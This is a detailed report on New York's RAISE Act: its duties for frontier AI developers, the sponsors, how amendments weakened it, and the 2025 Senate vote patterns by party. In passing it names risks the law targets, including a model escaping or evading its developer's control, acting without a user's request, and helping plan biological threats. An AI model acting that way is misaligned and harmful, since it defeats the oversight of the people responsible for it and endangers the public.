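# Sponsorship, votes and party positions on New York's RAISE Act

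## What the bill required and how New York's legislature votes

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that sets safety duties for companies that train the largest and most expensive artificial intelligence models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan, both Democrats, sponsored it. Both houses of the legislature passed it on 12 June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it that December.

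Democrats held large majorities in both houses and did not need Republican votes to pass the bill, but five Republicans put their names on it and many more voted for it. How far this support reflects the parties' views on AI safety depends partly on what the bill required and partly on how votes are counted, because the legislature records many yes votes from members who took no action.

### The duties

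Members voted on the bill's second amended text, dated 9 June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). This text is called the B print because each amendment adds a letter to a New York bill's number. A later bill changed the law.

Most of the duties concerned planning and disclosure. Before deploying one of its biggest models, a company had to put in place a written "safety and security protocol". Deployment included releasing the model to outsiders and the company's own use of it for anything other than training or evaluation. The protocol had to describe the company's protections against catastrophic harm and against theft or misuse of the model. It also had to explain in detail how the company tested for danger, including whether the model could evade its developer's control or help to create another such model, and name the senior staff responsible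 for compliance.

The company then had to publish the protocol. It could redact trade secrets, private data and anything whose release would endanger the public, and it had to send the same redacted copy to the state attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Those offices could request a fuller version, with only the redactions federal law required. The company had to keep the unredacted protocol, along with test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, while the model was in use and for five years afterward. It had to review the protocol every year and publish it again after any material change.

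The company had 72 hours to notify the state after learning of a "safety incident", or of facts that gave it reasonable grounds to believe one had happened. Incidents could include theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model does), unauthorized use of a model, a critical failure of the company's controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. Unless a catastrophe had actually occurred, an event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence that the risk of one had increased.

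The bill also imposed two duties beyond paperwork. The company had to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a term the bill defined narrowly. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the law firm Hunton's summary for clients, lists this ban first, which seems right because the ban was the duty most likely to keep a finished model off the market. The ban was still much weaker than a licensing requirement, because the bill did not define "unreasonable" and no official had to approve a model in advance. The company made the first judgement, and the attorney general could challenge it in court.

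Only the attorney general could sue under the act. The civil penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one, and a court could also order the company to comply. Every company the act covered had spent more than $100 million on computing power, so the maximum fine for a first violation was less than a tenth of that spending.

### Who had to comply

The bill applied to "large developers" of "frontier models". It defined a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in compute. That cost included only the final training run, not failed experiments, and was calculated at average published US cloud prices, even if a company could train more cheaply on its own chips.

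A model could also qualify through knowledge distillation, a common technique in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one so that it picks up similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million.

The act defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. It exempted universities when they were doing academic research. A buyer who acquired all the rights to a frontier model also took on the developer's duties. The act covered any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, wherever its owner was based.

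The text names no company, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, almost certainly met both tests. A start-up that pays OpenAI for access to its models and builds a legal research tool on them would not meet them, because it has trained no frontier model. A firm that spends $6 million distilling a compact model from someone else's large one has trained a frontier model under the definition. But if it has no other training costs, it is about $94 million short of being a large developer, so the bill would impose no duties on it.

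The bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If someone other than the developer inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it, and the harm had to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable. Everyday complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or chatbots that give bad advice, fell outside the definition.

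### From sponsor to governor

A New York bill becomes law only if both houses pass the same text, so sponsors usually file identical bills in each. The RAISE Act was S6953 in the Senate and A6453 in the Assembly. The member who introduces a bill is its prime sponsor and keeps exclusive control of it. Other members can add their names as cosponsors ("multi-sponsors" in the rulebooks).

Legislators cosponsor a bill by filing a signed form. The *Rules of the Senate of the State of New York* (2025) allow a senator to join until a committee has approved the bill. The *Rules of the Assembly of the State of New York* (2025) allow members to join until final passage, but the prime sponsor must also sign, so an Assembly cosponsor from the other party has the prime sponsor's consent. A member of either house can withdraw by filing another form. Neither house reprints a bill just to update the names,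 so the printed list can be out of date.

Each party's members in each house form a conference. In 2025 Democrats were the majority conference in both houses and Republicans the minority. The majority's leaders appoint the committee chairs and decide which bills come up on a given day, so a bill they dislike has little chance of reaching the floor.

The Senate handles most bills on its calendar with a quick reading. The clerk reads the bill's number and title, then its last section, which is normally the date it takes effect, and a roll call follows without debate. Unless five senators ask for a full call, the clerk calls only five names, two of them the party leaders', and then announces who voted no and who was absent. Senators who raise no objection count as voting yes. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the transcript for the day the RAISE Act passed, shows many bills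 passing this way with 55 or 59 ayes.

Senators can and do vote against bills on a quick reading. The first bill on that day's calendar, from the Democrat Michael Gianaris, passed 41 to 14 on a quick reading, and Republicans cast all 14 no votes. A senator can also take two minutes during the roll call to explain a vote. So a Republican who disliked a bill could go on record against it without holding up the session.

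A senator who wants a bill debated says "Lay it aside", and the clerk moves on, leaving the debate for later. The written rule mentions only the majority leader laying bills aside, and the glossary in the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* adds the bill's sponsor. In practice, minority senators do it too. On 12 June, Anthony Palumbo, a Republican from Long Island, laid aside two bills on prison law. If nobody lays a bill aside, the minority has passed up its chance to force a debate.

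In the Assembly, the majority leader opens the day by announcing which bills will go through by consent and which are for debate. During debate, each member has 15 minutes to question the sponsor and then speak on the bill. On an ordinary fast roll call, members who oppose a bill enter a no electronically and the clerk records everyone else as a yes. Fifteen members can demand a slow roll call, in which each member votes individually.

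The Assembly holds party votes, although its voting rule does not mention them. The New York State Assembly (2025) transcript for 16 June, four days after the RAISE Act passed, gives an example, on a bill to protect people who provide or receive abortions and gender-affirming care from legal action by other states. After debate closed, the presiding member announced that someone had requested a party vote. Mary Beth Walsh, for the Republicans, said that her conference would vote no but that members who wished to vote yes could do so at their desks. Crystal Peoples-Stokes, the Democratic majority leader, said that her conference would vote yes but that members were free to vote otherwise.

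A Republican who does nothing is counted as a yes on a fast roll call, but is counted with the conference's position on a party vote. The totals from a party vote therefore mostly reflect the positions that party leaders announced. The exceptions reflect individual decisions, because those members had to act to be counted differently from their party.

Both houses must pass an identical bill, so one usually drops its own version and takes up the other's. This is called substitution, and it is routine. The Senate began its 12 June session with 18 such motions in a row. The same day, the Assembly substituted the Senate's RAISE bill for its own, so both houses' final votes are on S6953-B.

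The New York State Senate's rules allow thirty days for sending a passed bill to the governor, but the sponsor can ask to hold it longer, so a bill passed in June may not arrive until December. While the legislature is formally in session, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. After the year's final adjournment, the governor has thirty days, and a bill not signed by then dies.

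Instead of simply signing or vetoing a bill, the governor can sign it in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill that changes it. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because every signed bill gets a chapter number (the RAISE Act is Chapter 699 of 2025, according to the round-up *2025 end of session report*). The governor, the leaders of both houses and the sponsors negotiate in private, according to the watchdog group Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), and as far as the group knows, the agreement is a handshake deal. The original text is law until the governor signs the amendment, usually between January and March.

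Chapter amendments range from correcting a cross-reference to removing most of a bill's substance. In the 16 June debate, Assemblymember Steven Otis, a Democrat, said a chapter amendment had reduced a 2024 bill on state agencies' use of automated tools in employment decisions to mostly transparency and disclosure. Members voting on the RAISE Act could expect similar bargaining over it. The text they voted on in June might never take effect as written, which made it somewhat easier to vote yes.

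### Seats and regions

Stateside (2025), a government-affairs firm, counted the seats on 6 June 2025, six days before the votes, and listed no vacancies. Ballotpedia's *2025 New York legislative session* gives the same majorities. Passing a bill takes a majority of all the seats in a house, not just of the members present, and overriding a veto takes two thirds.

| House | Democrats | Republicans | Votes to pass a bill | Votes to override a veto |
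|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 41 | 22 | 32 | 42 |
| Assembly | 103 | 47 | 76 | 100 |

Democrats could have passed the RAISE Act alone with nine votes to spare in the Senate and 27 in the Assembly. Republican votes could have been decisive only in a Senate vote to override a veto, because Democrats were one vote short of the required two thirds there.

New York has no official line between upstate and downstate. Downstate here means New York City, Long Island, and Westchester and Rockland counties just north of the city. Upstate is the rest of the state. Orange and Putnam counties therefore count as upstate, although many of their residents commute to the city and some New Yorkers would draw the line further north.

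### Timeline

Bores introduced the Assembly bill on 5 March 2025, according to the AI law database AGORA's entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Gounardes introduced the companion Senate bill on 27 March. According to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), Gounardes amended the Senate bill on 3 and 9 June, both houses passed it on 12 June, and it went to the governor on 9 December. Hochul signed it on 19 December, and Gounardes announced the signing that day in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

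## Who sponsored the bill, and how the list grew as the text was narrowed

By the end of 2025 the RAISE Act had 65 sponsors across the two houses, 60 Democrats and five Republicans. The Republicans were Assemblymembers Keith Brown, Josh Jensen and Michael Tannousis and Senators George Borrello and Tony Palumbo. All five had signed on by 9 June, three days before the bill passed, and two of them almost certainly did so when the bill was stricter than the version that passed. Press releases and news reports tended to name only Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, which can give the impression that the bill had no Republican sponsors.

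### The prime sponsors' case

Bores has a background in computer science. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* described his proposal as an attempt to bring back ideas from SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, a March 2025 analysis from a firm that tracks state legislation, also traced the proposal to SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had just proposed a more modest successor in California. It kept the whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, which MultiState counted among the less controversial parts of SB 1047, but left out the safety reporting for the time being. Bores's bill also had whistleblower protections, but it centered on safety reporting.

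Bores mainly argued that the bill was small. He told TechSpective (2025) that it applied only to "the absolute largest builders", those spending more than $100 million on a final training run. He listed three duties: to have a safety plan, to disclose critical incidents, and not to release a model if the company's testing showed an unreasonable risk. His description of the last duty slightly understates the ban, which applied whether or not the developer's own tests had found the risk.

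Bores also had to answer the objection that regulation kills innovation and drives companies away. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an article he wrote for Transformer after the bill passed, he pointed to two earlier New York laws. Since 2017 the state has required financial institutions to meet cybersecurity standards, and the SHIELD Act of 2019 requires data security from any business that handles New Yorkers' information. Under these laws, companies must run security programs, document them and report breaches, much as the RAISE Act would require, and the financial industry has stayed in New York.

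The comparison works well for planning and reporting but less well for the deployment ban, since neither law, as Bores described it, keeps a product off the market. The bill's scope arguably gave him a better answer, since a company could not escape the bill by moving its offices to another state. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) predicted that this would create a national standard in practice.

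On the day the bill passed, Bores said New York was about to do "what Americans have been screaming for", in a statement carried by MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025). By November he was running for Congress with AI as a main theme, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025).

In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. He noted that many large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to. He argued that putting the promise into law would remove the incentive to cut corners. As evidence of danger, his office cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that warned of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over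 AI systems. It also cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

According to the press release, the bill would make companies publish safety protocols and risk evaluations, make them disclose serious incidents, and let the attorney general seek penalties. The release did not mention the deployment ban. It also somewhat overstated what companies had to publish, because the B print required them to keep their test results but not to make them public.

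A sponsor from either party could make these arguments. The sponsors criticized Republicans by name only over a federal matter. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) attacked a plan by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years. They argued that nobody can declare a fast-changing technology safe and then leave it unwatched for a decade, and they offered the RAISE Act as an example of what states could do instead. They made this argument on 12 May, in the same spring that Republicans in the state legislature were adding their names to the bill.

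### How the two lists grew

The New York State Senate's bill database lists Bores as the only sponsor on the first print of the Assembly bill, dated 5 March, and Gounardes as the only sponsor on the first print of the Senate bill, dated 27 March. The table includes the prime sponsors in every count. The late-March figure comes from the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*, and the final figures come from two pages on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, *NY A06453* (2025) and *NY S06953* (2025).

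| List | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, 5 March | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Assembly, late March | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Assembly, 9 June (B print) | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| Assembly, final | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Senate, 27 March | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Senate, 9 June (B print) | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Senate, final | 15 | 2 | 17 |

The Assembly appears to list cosponsors in the order they signed. On the New York State Senate's copy of the Assembly B print, the 17 cosponsors from late March come first, in the same order as before, and the newer names follow. Brown and Tannousis are listed together shortly after the March group. Sixteen Democrats come between them and Jensen, who is third from the end.

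An older copy of the list, on another tracking site, helps show when Brown, Tannousis and Jensen signed. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) gives 29 May as the date of the bill's latest action. The next action came on 9 June, so the copy probably dates from between those two days. It includes Brown and Tannousis but not Jensen. Brown and Tannousis therefore signed between late March and early June, and Jensen probably signed shortly before the B print came out.

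Borrello and Palumbo signed on as cosponsors after 27 March and no later than 9 June. The Senate lists cosponsors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show more precisely when they joined.

Eleven more members, all Democrats, appear only on the final lists. Seven are in the Assembly: Emily Gallagher, Judy Griffin, Anna Kelles, Steven Otis, Michaelle Solages, David Weprin and Aron Wieder. Griffin was apparently the last of the seven to sign on, since LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06453* lists the other six but not her. The four in the Senate are Kristen Gonzalez, Michelle Hinchey, Rachel May and Lea Webb. Under the two houses' deadlines for adding cosponsors, all eleven should have signed on by 12 June.

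The bill had some Republican sponsors, but Democrats were much more likely to sponsor it. About 44% of Assembly Democrats sponsored it, compared with 6% of Assembly Republicans. In the Senate, the shares were about 37% and 9%.

The five members' reasons for signing are harder to establish, because the printed bill doesn't include them. Neither the prime sponsors' press releases nor MultiState's account of the bill's passage quotes any of the five. Their motives could range from worry about AI-assisted weapons to a favor for a colleague.

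### What the amendments took out

The March text was much more demanding than the one that passed. The sponsors amended the Assembly bill on 16 May and 9 June, and the Senate bill on 3 June and 9 June. The table compares the three Senate versions: the original, the first amended text, and the B print.

| Provision | 27 March | 3 June | 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit by an outside firm | Required | Required | Removed |
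| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Included | Removed |
| Safety protocol before a company's first qualifying training run | Required and published | Required and sent to the state | Removed |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | All covered | All covered | Covered only if compute cost exceeds $5 million |
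| Human role in a crime committed by a model | "Limited" | "Limited" | "No meaningful" |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Included | Included | Included |

The audit was probably the largest loss. Each year a developer would have had to hire an outside firm, give it unredacted material, and publish a redacted version of its report. The auditors would have had to identify any violations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. Without the audit, the attorney general could still demand a company's protocol, but no outsider would routinely check whether the company followed it.

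The whistleblower section covered employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. A developer could not punish them for reporting a danger to the company or the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe it existed. The protection held even if the company was complying with the law, which matters because an AI practice can be both legal and dangerous. A company that retaliated against an employee could owe that employee up to $10,000.

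The change to fines helped the biggest developers most. The March caps were percentages of what a company had spent on computing power to train its frontier models. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. The old and new caps are equal at $200 million of spending, so the amendment lowered the maximum fines for developers above that level and raised them for those between the $100 million threshold and $200 million.

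The March version of the bill required a company to write a safety protocol before starting a training run that would make it a large developer. The B print dropped that requirement, so such a company had no duties until it had trained the model. If a model did something dangerous during that first training run, the company would have had no duty to report it because it was not yet a large developer.

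Some of the most important changes were to the definition of critical harm, because the protocol, the safeguards, the ban and the incident reports all depended on it. If a terrorist used a model to help make a weapon, the March text attributed the harm to the developer when the developer's activities had made the attack "substantially easier or more likely". The B print requires those activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm to be foreseeable and preventable, which is much harder to prove in court.

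The wording on crimes by a model narrowed in a similar way, from "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human intervention". An AI agent that ran a fraud while a person approved an occasional step might have met the first standard, but it would be harder to argue that it met the second.

The June amendments also removed two provisions meant to stop companies from avoiding liability. One voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. The other required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to escape liability. The B print added a sentence confirming that a developer could argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

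A few changes added requirements. The 3 June text required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could evade human control or become more dangerous when run with more computing power. The 9 June text made a known case of critical harm reportable in itself. The 3 June text required developers to send protocols and incident reports only to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and the final version added the attorney general.

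### Who wanted the cuts

As prime sponsors, Bores and Gounardes must have accepted these changes, but it is less clear who asked for them. In its account of the bill's passage, MultiState reports that the audit requirement had raised concerns about its cost and effectiveness for developers, but it names no company. The week after the bill passed, a California working group on AI policy recommended broadly similar audits, so the idea still had expert support.

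For the whistleblower section, Bores gave MultiState his own reason, which was that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in question. There is some reason to believe him, since whistleblower protections were among the easier parts of SB 1047 for legislators to accept. But "most" leaves a gap of unknown size, and advisers who are not employees are an obvious group that might fall into it.

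Bores explained how amendments had curtailed the bill in a radio interview on 24 June, according to Capitol Pressroom's summary, *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025). Six months later, when the governor signed the bill, Gounardes's office said in a statement on the New York State Senate's website that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill the bill or water it down. This is a sponsor's description of his opponents, and it does not connect any lobbyist to a particular cut. These accounts also do not mention a Republican legislator asking for one.

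### Whether Republicans signed after the cuts

The dates suggest that two Republicans, Brown and Tannousis, joined before the sponsors removed the heaviest duties. Both were on the list before 9 June. The Senate text still contained audits and whistleblower protections on 3 June, and the Assembly's text of 16 May very probably did too. The sponsors were running matching bills, so it would have been odd for Gounardes to put forward audits on 3 June if Bores had already dropped them.

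The timing is less clear for the smaller changes. If the Assembly bill switched to fixed fines on 16 May, Brown and Tannousis may have signed before or after the switch. Jensen's name was on the B print when it came out, so he may have signed the stricter text in its last days, or signed because he knew what the new text would contain. The dates for Borrello and Palumbo are too imprecise to support either explanation.

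Even exact signing dates would not show why each member signed. A sponsor can promise a colleague that a cut is coming and collect the signature first, and a member who signs after a cut may not have cared about it. The eleven late Democrats are the only sponsors who clearly joined after the audits were removed, but that is not enough to conclude that audits had been keeping Democrats away. The session was ending and the bill was about to reach the floor, which is reason enough for a supporter to sign.

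### The committees

Committee votes would be a better test of Republican opinion on the stricter text, because members had to take a position on the bill in front of them. The bill's path through the committees is well documented, but the party split in their votes is not. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) lists no committee votes, but that is a gap in the tracker's data, since the Assembly's own page for the bill has a section for them.

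The Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology approved the bill on 29 May and sent it to the Codes Committee, which reviews bills carrying penalties. Science and Technology was the only committee to approve the Assembly bill before the June cuts, so its roll call would show whether its Republican members voted for a bill that very probably still required audits.

The bill was in the Codes Committee when Bores amended it on 9 June. Two days later the Assembly reassigned it to Ways and Means, its budget committee, so Codes seems never to have approved it. On 12 June Ways and Means sent it to the Rules Committee, which approved it the same day. The Assembly then substituted the Senate's version.

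The Senate used even fewer steps. Its Internet and Technology Committee had the bill from 27 March, and both Senate amendments were made there, but Open States records no approval by that committee. On 12 June the Senate moved the bill to its Rules Committee, which sent it to the floor the same day. Rules was therefore the only Senate committee to approve the bill, and the party breakdown of its vote is also missing from the tracker.

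These shortcuts reduced how often Republicans had to take a position before the floor vote. They are not a sign of a fight, because both houses move many bills through their Rules committees in the last days of a session.

### What a cosponsor commits to

A cosponsor takes on no work and can still vote against the bill. Cosponsors also stay listed when the prime sponsor amends the text, so Brown and Tannousis did not have to sign again after 9 June for their names to appear on the B print, which did not require audits. Their names are therefore weak evidence that they preferred the B print to the earlier version, or even that they had read it.

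Any sponsor could have withdrawn over the cuts or the lobbying, but every name on the two B prints is still on the final lists. Democrats who wanted strict rules may have stayed on because they thought a weaker bill was better than none, while Republicans who stayed on remained publicly attached to a bill that technology investors were trying to stop.

The three Assembly Republicans needed Bores's consent to co-sponsor the bill, and he had good reason to give it. Co-sponsors from the minority party help a sponsor present a bill as common sense rather than a party cause, and Bores later cited Republican support when he defended the act in Transformer. The Republican sponsorships may therefore partly reflect how hard the sponsors recruited, as well as how much the five Republicans cared about frontier AI.

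Still, each of the five had to act to get on the list, so their signatures are better evidence of individual support than a silent yes on a quick roll call. A missing signature is much weaker evidence of opposition, since more than half of the Democrats in each house never signed their own party's bill.

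## The Senate vote

The Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1 on 12 June 2025. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only no vote, so every Republican who took part was counted as voting yes. No senator asked for a debate, and only the sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, spoke about the bill. The Assembly debated the bill and passed it later that day.

Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* accurately describes the Senate vote as near-unanimous. But in a fast roll call, a senator who does nothing counts as a yes, so a lopsided total can come from agreement, indifference or lack of time. Comparing this vote with the same senators' votes on other bills that day helps to tell these explanations apart.

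### From committee to roll call

The Senate met from 1:38 p.m. until 12:19 a.m. the next day, according to the New York State Senate transcript. Near the start, Michael Gianaris, the Democrat managing the floor, sent the Rules Committee to meet in another room while the clerk read the day's first list of bills. The committee sent back 89 bills, which became a supplemental calendar. The RAISE Act, Calendar 1889, was 24th on that list.

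The Rules Committee approved the bill 20 to 0, according to PolicyRisk's page on S 6953. The site wrongly labels Jamaal Bailey, a Bronx Democrat, as a Republican, but its total for the floor vote matches the transcript. If the committee figure is also right, no Republican on the committee voted against the bill. However, the members had 89 bills to consider, so they probably spent very little time on this one.

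On the floor, the clerk announced the bill only by its number, its sponsor and the words "an act to amend the General Business Law", without mentioning AI. Senators have other ways to find out what a bill does, but anyone relying on the floor proceedings alone would have learned its subject only after the roll call, when Gounardes rose to explain his vote.

Gounardes said he was talking about the most expensive and powerful systems under development, not people using ChatGPT or Gemini to answer questions. He said leading computer scientists and the heads of AI companies had warned that the technology could do great harm. He cited a recent New York Times article in which, he said, the chief executive of Anthropic, a large AI developer, asked government to require safety plans. No law required such plans, he said, and New York's would be the first in the country to do so.

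He described the bill almost entirely as a requirement to write safety plans. He did not mention the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, or the fines. He also said AI was already "fully capable of" creating chemical and biological weapons. His office cited a weaker finding from OpenAI that day, that a model could help experts with planning.

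No one replied, and the clerk announced the result.

### Who voted

Fifty-nine of the 63 senators voted, and the New York State Senate (2025) tallies for the session list the other four as excused. The transcript doesn't name senators who vote yes, but party-line votes on the same calendar show which Republicans were present. The same 21 Republicans voted no on three bills, and the only one missing from those lists is Dean Murray of Long Island, who was apparently one of the four excused senators.

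The 58 yes votes on the RAISE Act came from 37 Democrats and 21 Republicans. The Democrats alone had five more votes than the 32 needed to pass it, so a Republican who disliked the bill could have voted no without changing the result.

Cooney did not explain his vote against the bill. Four bills later that evening, he spoke in favor of a measure on school construction in Rochester. His end-of-session statement, the New York State Senate's *Senator Cooney Finishes The 2025 Senate Session Strong* (2025), lists his priorities as road safety, health care and children's needs. He had voted for a broader AI bill, on algorithmic discrimination, earlier on the same calendar, so he did not oppose all regulation of AI. He could have objected to something specific in the RAISE Act, or he could have pressed the wrong button and never corrected his vote.

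### Other votes on the same day

The table compares the RAISE Act with seven other bills the Senate passed during the same session. Senators debated only the last of them.

| Calendar number | What the bill concerned | Result | Republicans voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | One man's application for disability retirement benefits | 59–0 | 0 |
| 1889 | RAISE Act (S6953B) | 58–1 | 0 |
| 297 | Warnings on generative AI systems (S934A) | 54–1 | 1 |
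| 1867 | Algorithmic discrimination (S1169A) | 50–9 | 9 |
| 1808 | Speed limiters for repeat speeders' cars | 44–15 | 15 |
| 1911 | An amendment to the Tax Law | 38–21 | 21 |
| 1947 | An amendment to the Public Officers Law | 38–21 | 21 |
| 1951 | New judicial districts in western and central New York | 38–21 | 21 |

Two other bills, Calendars 1911 and 1947, drew party-line votes without debate. The clerk read both quickly, and all 21 Republicans voted no. The Republican conference could therefore oppose a bill as a group without holding up the session, but it did not do so on the RAISE Act.

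The speed limiter bill, which Gounardes also sponsored, helps rule out the explanation that Republicans supported the RAISE Act as a favor to him. It would let courts order devices that slow down the cars of drivers with repeated violations. Fifteen Republicans opposed it, including George Borrello, who cosponsored the RAISE Act. Stephen Chan, a Republican whose district is next to the site of a fatal crash that Gounardes described, voted yes but expressed doubts. No Republican expressed such doubts about the RAISE Act.

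S934A, by the Democrat Kristen Gonzalez, was apparently her proposal to make generative AI systems warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Mark Walczyk, a Republican, cast the only vote against it, which shows that a lone Republican could oppose a mild AI bill on a quick reading. He did not oppose the RAISE Act a few hours later.

A margin of 58 to 1 was common. Of the 82 bills the Senate passed on quick readings from the supplemental calendar, 36 had no opposition and 21, including the RAISE Act, had one opponent. Together these made up about 70% of the bills. Many of them were very local. For example, the three bills immediately before the RAISE Act were property tax exemptions in Nassau County, and each passed 58 to 1.

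Tom O'Mara, a Republican, cast the only no vote on all three. He voted against 24 of the 82 bills, and Alexis Weik, another Republican, voted against 22. Republicans cast 12 of the 21 lone no votes on the calendar. Some of these votes were probably habitual. O'Mara, for example, opposed a series of property tax exemptions, and Monica Martinez, a Democrat, was the only opponent of four bills on alcohol sales. But these senators were following the calendar closely enough to vote no often, and neither O'Mara nor Weik voted against the RAISE Act when it came up next.

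Republicans could also force a debate on a bill by laying it aside. Andrew Lanza, a Republican from Staten Island, did this with six bills on the supplemental calendar, five of them near its end. One of the six was the plan for new judicial districts. Anthony Palumbo, the other Republican cosponsor of the RAISE Act, questioned Gianaris about the plan at length, and Walczyk complained that the bill, introduced that Monday, was only three days old, the minimum before a vote.

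The final text of the RAISE Act was equally new, since its B print was also dated that Monday. Senators could have objected on that procedural ground, but nobody complained. The two cases are not quite comparable, because the RAISE Act had been before the Senate since March and the latest amendments had mostly weakened it.

### The vote on algorithmic discrimination

The closest comparison is S1169A, also called the New York AI Act. Like the RAISE Act, it was a Democratic bill regulating AI, and the Senate passed it without debate from the same calendar. City & State (2025) described it as an attempt to make AI development more transparent, set ethical guidelines and combat discrimination in machine learning. Machine learning builds software by training it on data, and that software can discriminate if, for example, an employer uses it to sort job applicants and it treats one group worse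 than another.

The two bills differed greatly in whom they covered. The RAISE Act applied only to the largest developers, whereas bills on algorithmic discrimination generally place duties on any organization that uses AI tools, as MultiState noted. Such a bill can apply to a hospital, a bank or a medium-sized employer in a senator's district.

The clerk first read ten names as voting against S1169A, then corrected herself and counted Lanza as a yes. That left nine opponents, all Republicans: Borrello, Chan, Joseph Griffo, O'Mara, Steven Rhoads, Daniel Stec, James Tedisco, Walczyk and Weik. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* gives 51 to 8, with Chan voting yes. He may have changed his vote after the clerk announced the result, in which case the final record has eight Republicans opposed.

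Borrello's votes stand out because he had cosponsored the RAISE Act. He explained neither vote on the floor. The difference in scope is a plausible reason, since a senator who worries about the cost of regulation for ordinary businesses can oppose S1169A and still support duties for a few very large AI companies. But Borrello also voted against many other bills that day, including eight more of the 82 on quick readings, so his vote against S1169A may have had little to do with AI. His support for the RAISE Act is more informative than that vote because he had to sign a form to become a cosponsor.

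By contrast, Palumbo and Robert Ortt, the Senate Republican leader, voted for both the safety bill and the discrimination bill, S1169A. So did most Republican senators. Of the 21 who voted on S1169A, 13 supported it according to FastDemocracy, or 12 according to the total announced on the floor.

The Assembly did not pass S1169A, and the Senate voted on an amended version a year later, on 3 June 2026. It passed by a smaller margin, 48 to 13, with only nine Republicans voting yes. Palumbo, Pamela Helming, Jack Martins and Peter Oberacker had supported it in 2025 but were not among the yes votes this time, and neither was Cooney. FastDemocracy does not name the opponents, so some of these five may have missed the vote. At least 11 of the 13 no votes must have come from Republicans, compared with eight in FastDemocracy's count for 2025.

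### What Republican senators' votes mean

Republican senators may have accepted safety duties for the largest AI developers while resisting rules on bias. This interpretation fits eight of them well. They voted against S1169A, the discrimination bill, and 22 bills later voted for the RAISE Act. There was no debate on either bill, and little else explains why they treated two Democratic AI bills differently. The 2026 vote suggests that Republican resistance to the discrimination bill grew, although the amendments may account for some of the change.

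The interpretation is too strong as a description of the whole Republican conference in 2025, since a majority of the Republicans who voted supported both bills. The different results may also have had causes that had little to do with safety or bias. The RAISE Act had two Republican cosponsors, which could have reassured colleagues who had not studied it. S1169A amended the Civil Rights Law, and some senators may have objected to expanding that law regardless of the technology involved.

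A more skeptical interpretation, which has good support, is that an undebated yes on a crowded day shows almost nothing. Silence counted as a yes, most bills passed with little or no opposition, and the only description senators heard on the floor made the RAISE Act sound like a simple planning requirement. The vote doesn't show how many Republicans had read the bill, let alone how many thought advanced AI might kill large numbers of people.

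None of the 21 Republicans objected strongly enough to vote no. That is weaker than support, but it is informative because Republicans opposed many other bills in the same session, sometimes as a group and sometimes individually, and forced debates on several more. City & State reported intense last-minute lobbying against AI regulation by technology companies with billionaire backers. If those companies sought Republican help in the Senate, they did not gain a single vote against the bill.

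The result is also weak evidence of how Republicans would have treated a stricter bill. The sponsors had removed the yearly outside audits and the whistleblower protections by 12 June, so senators never voted on the version most likely to provoke opposition.

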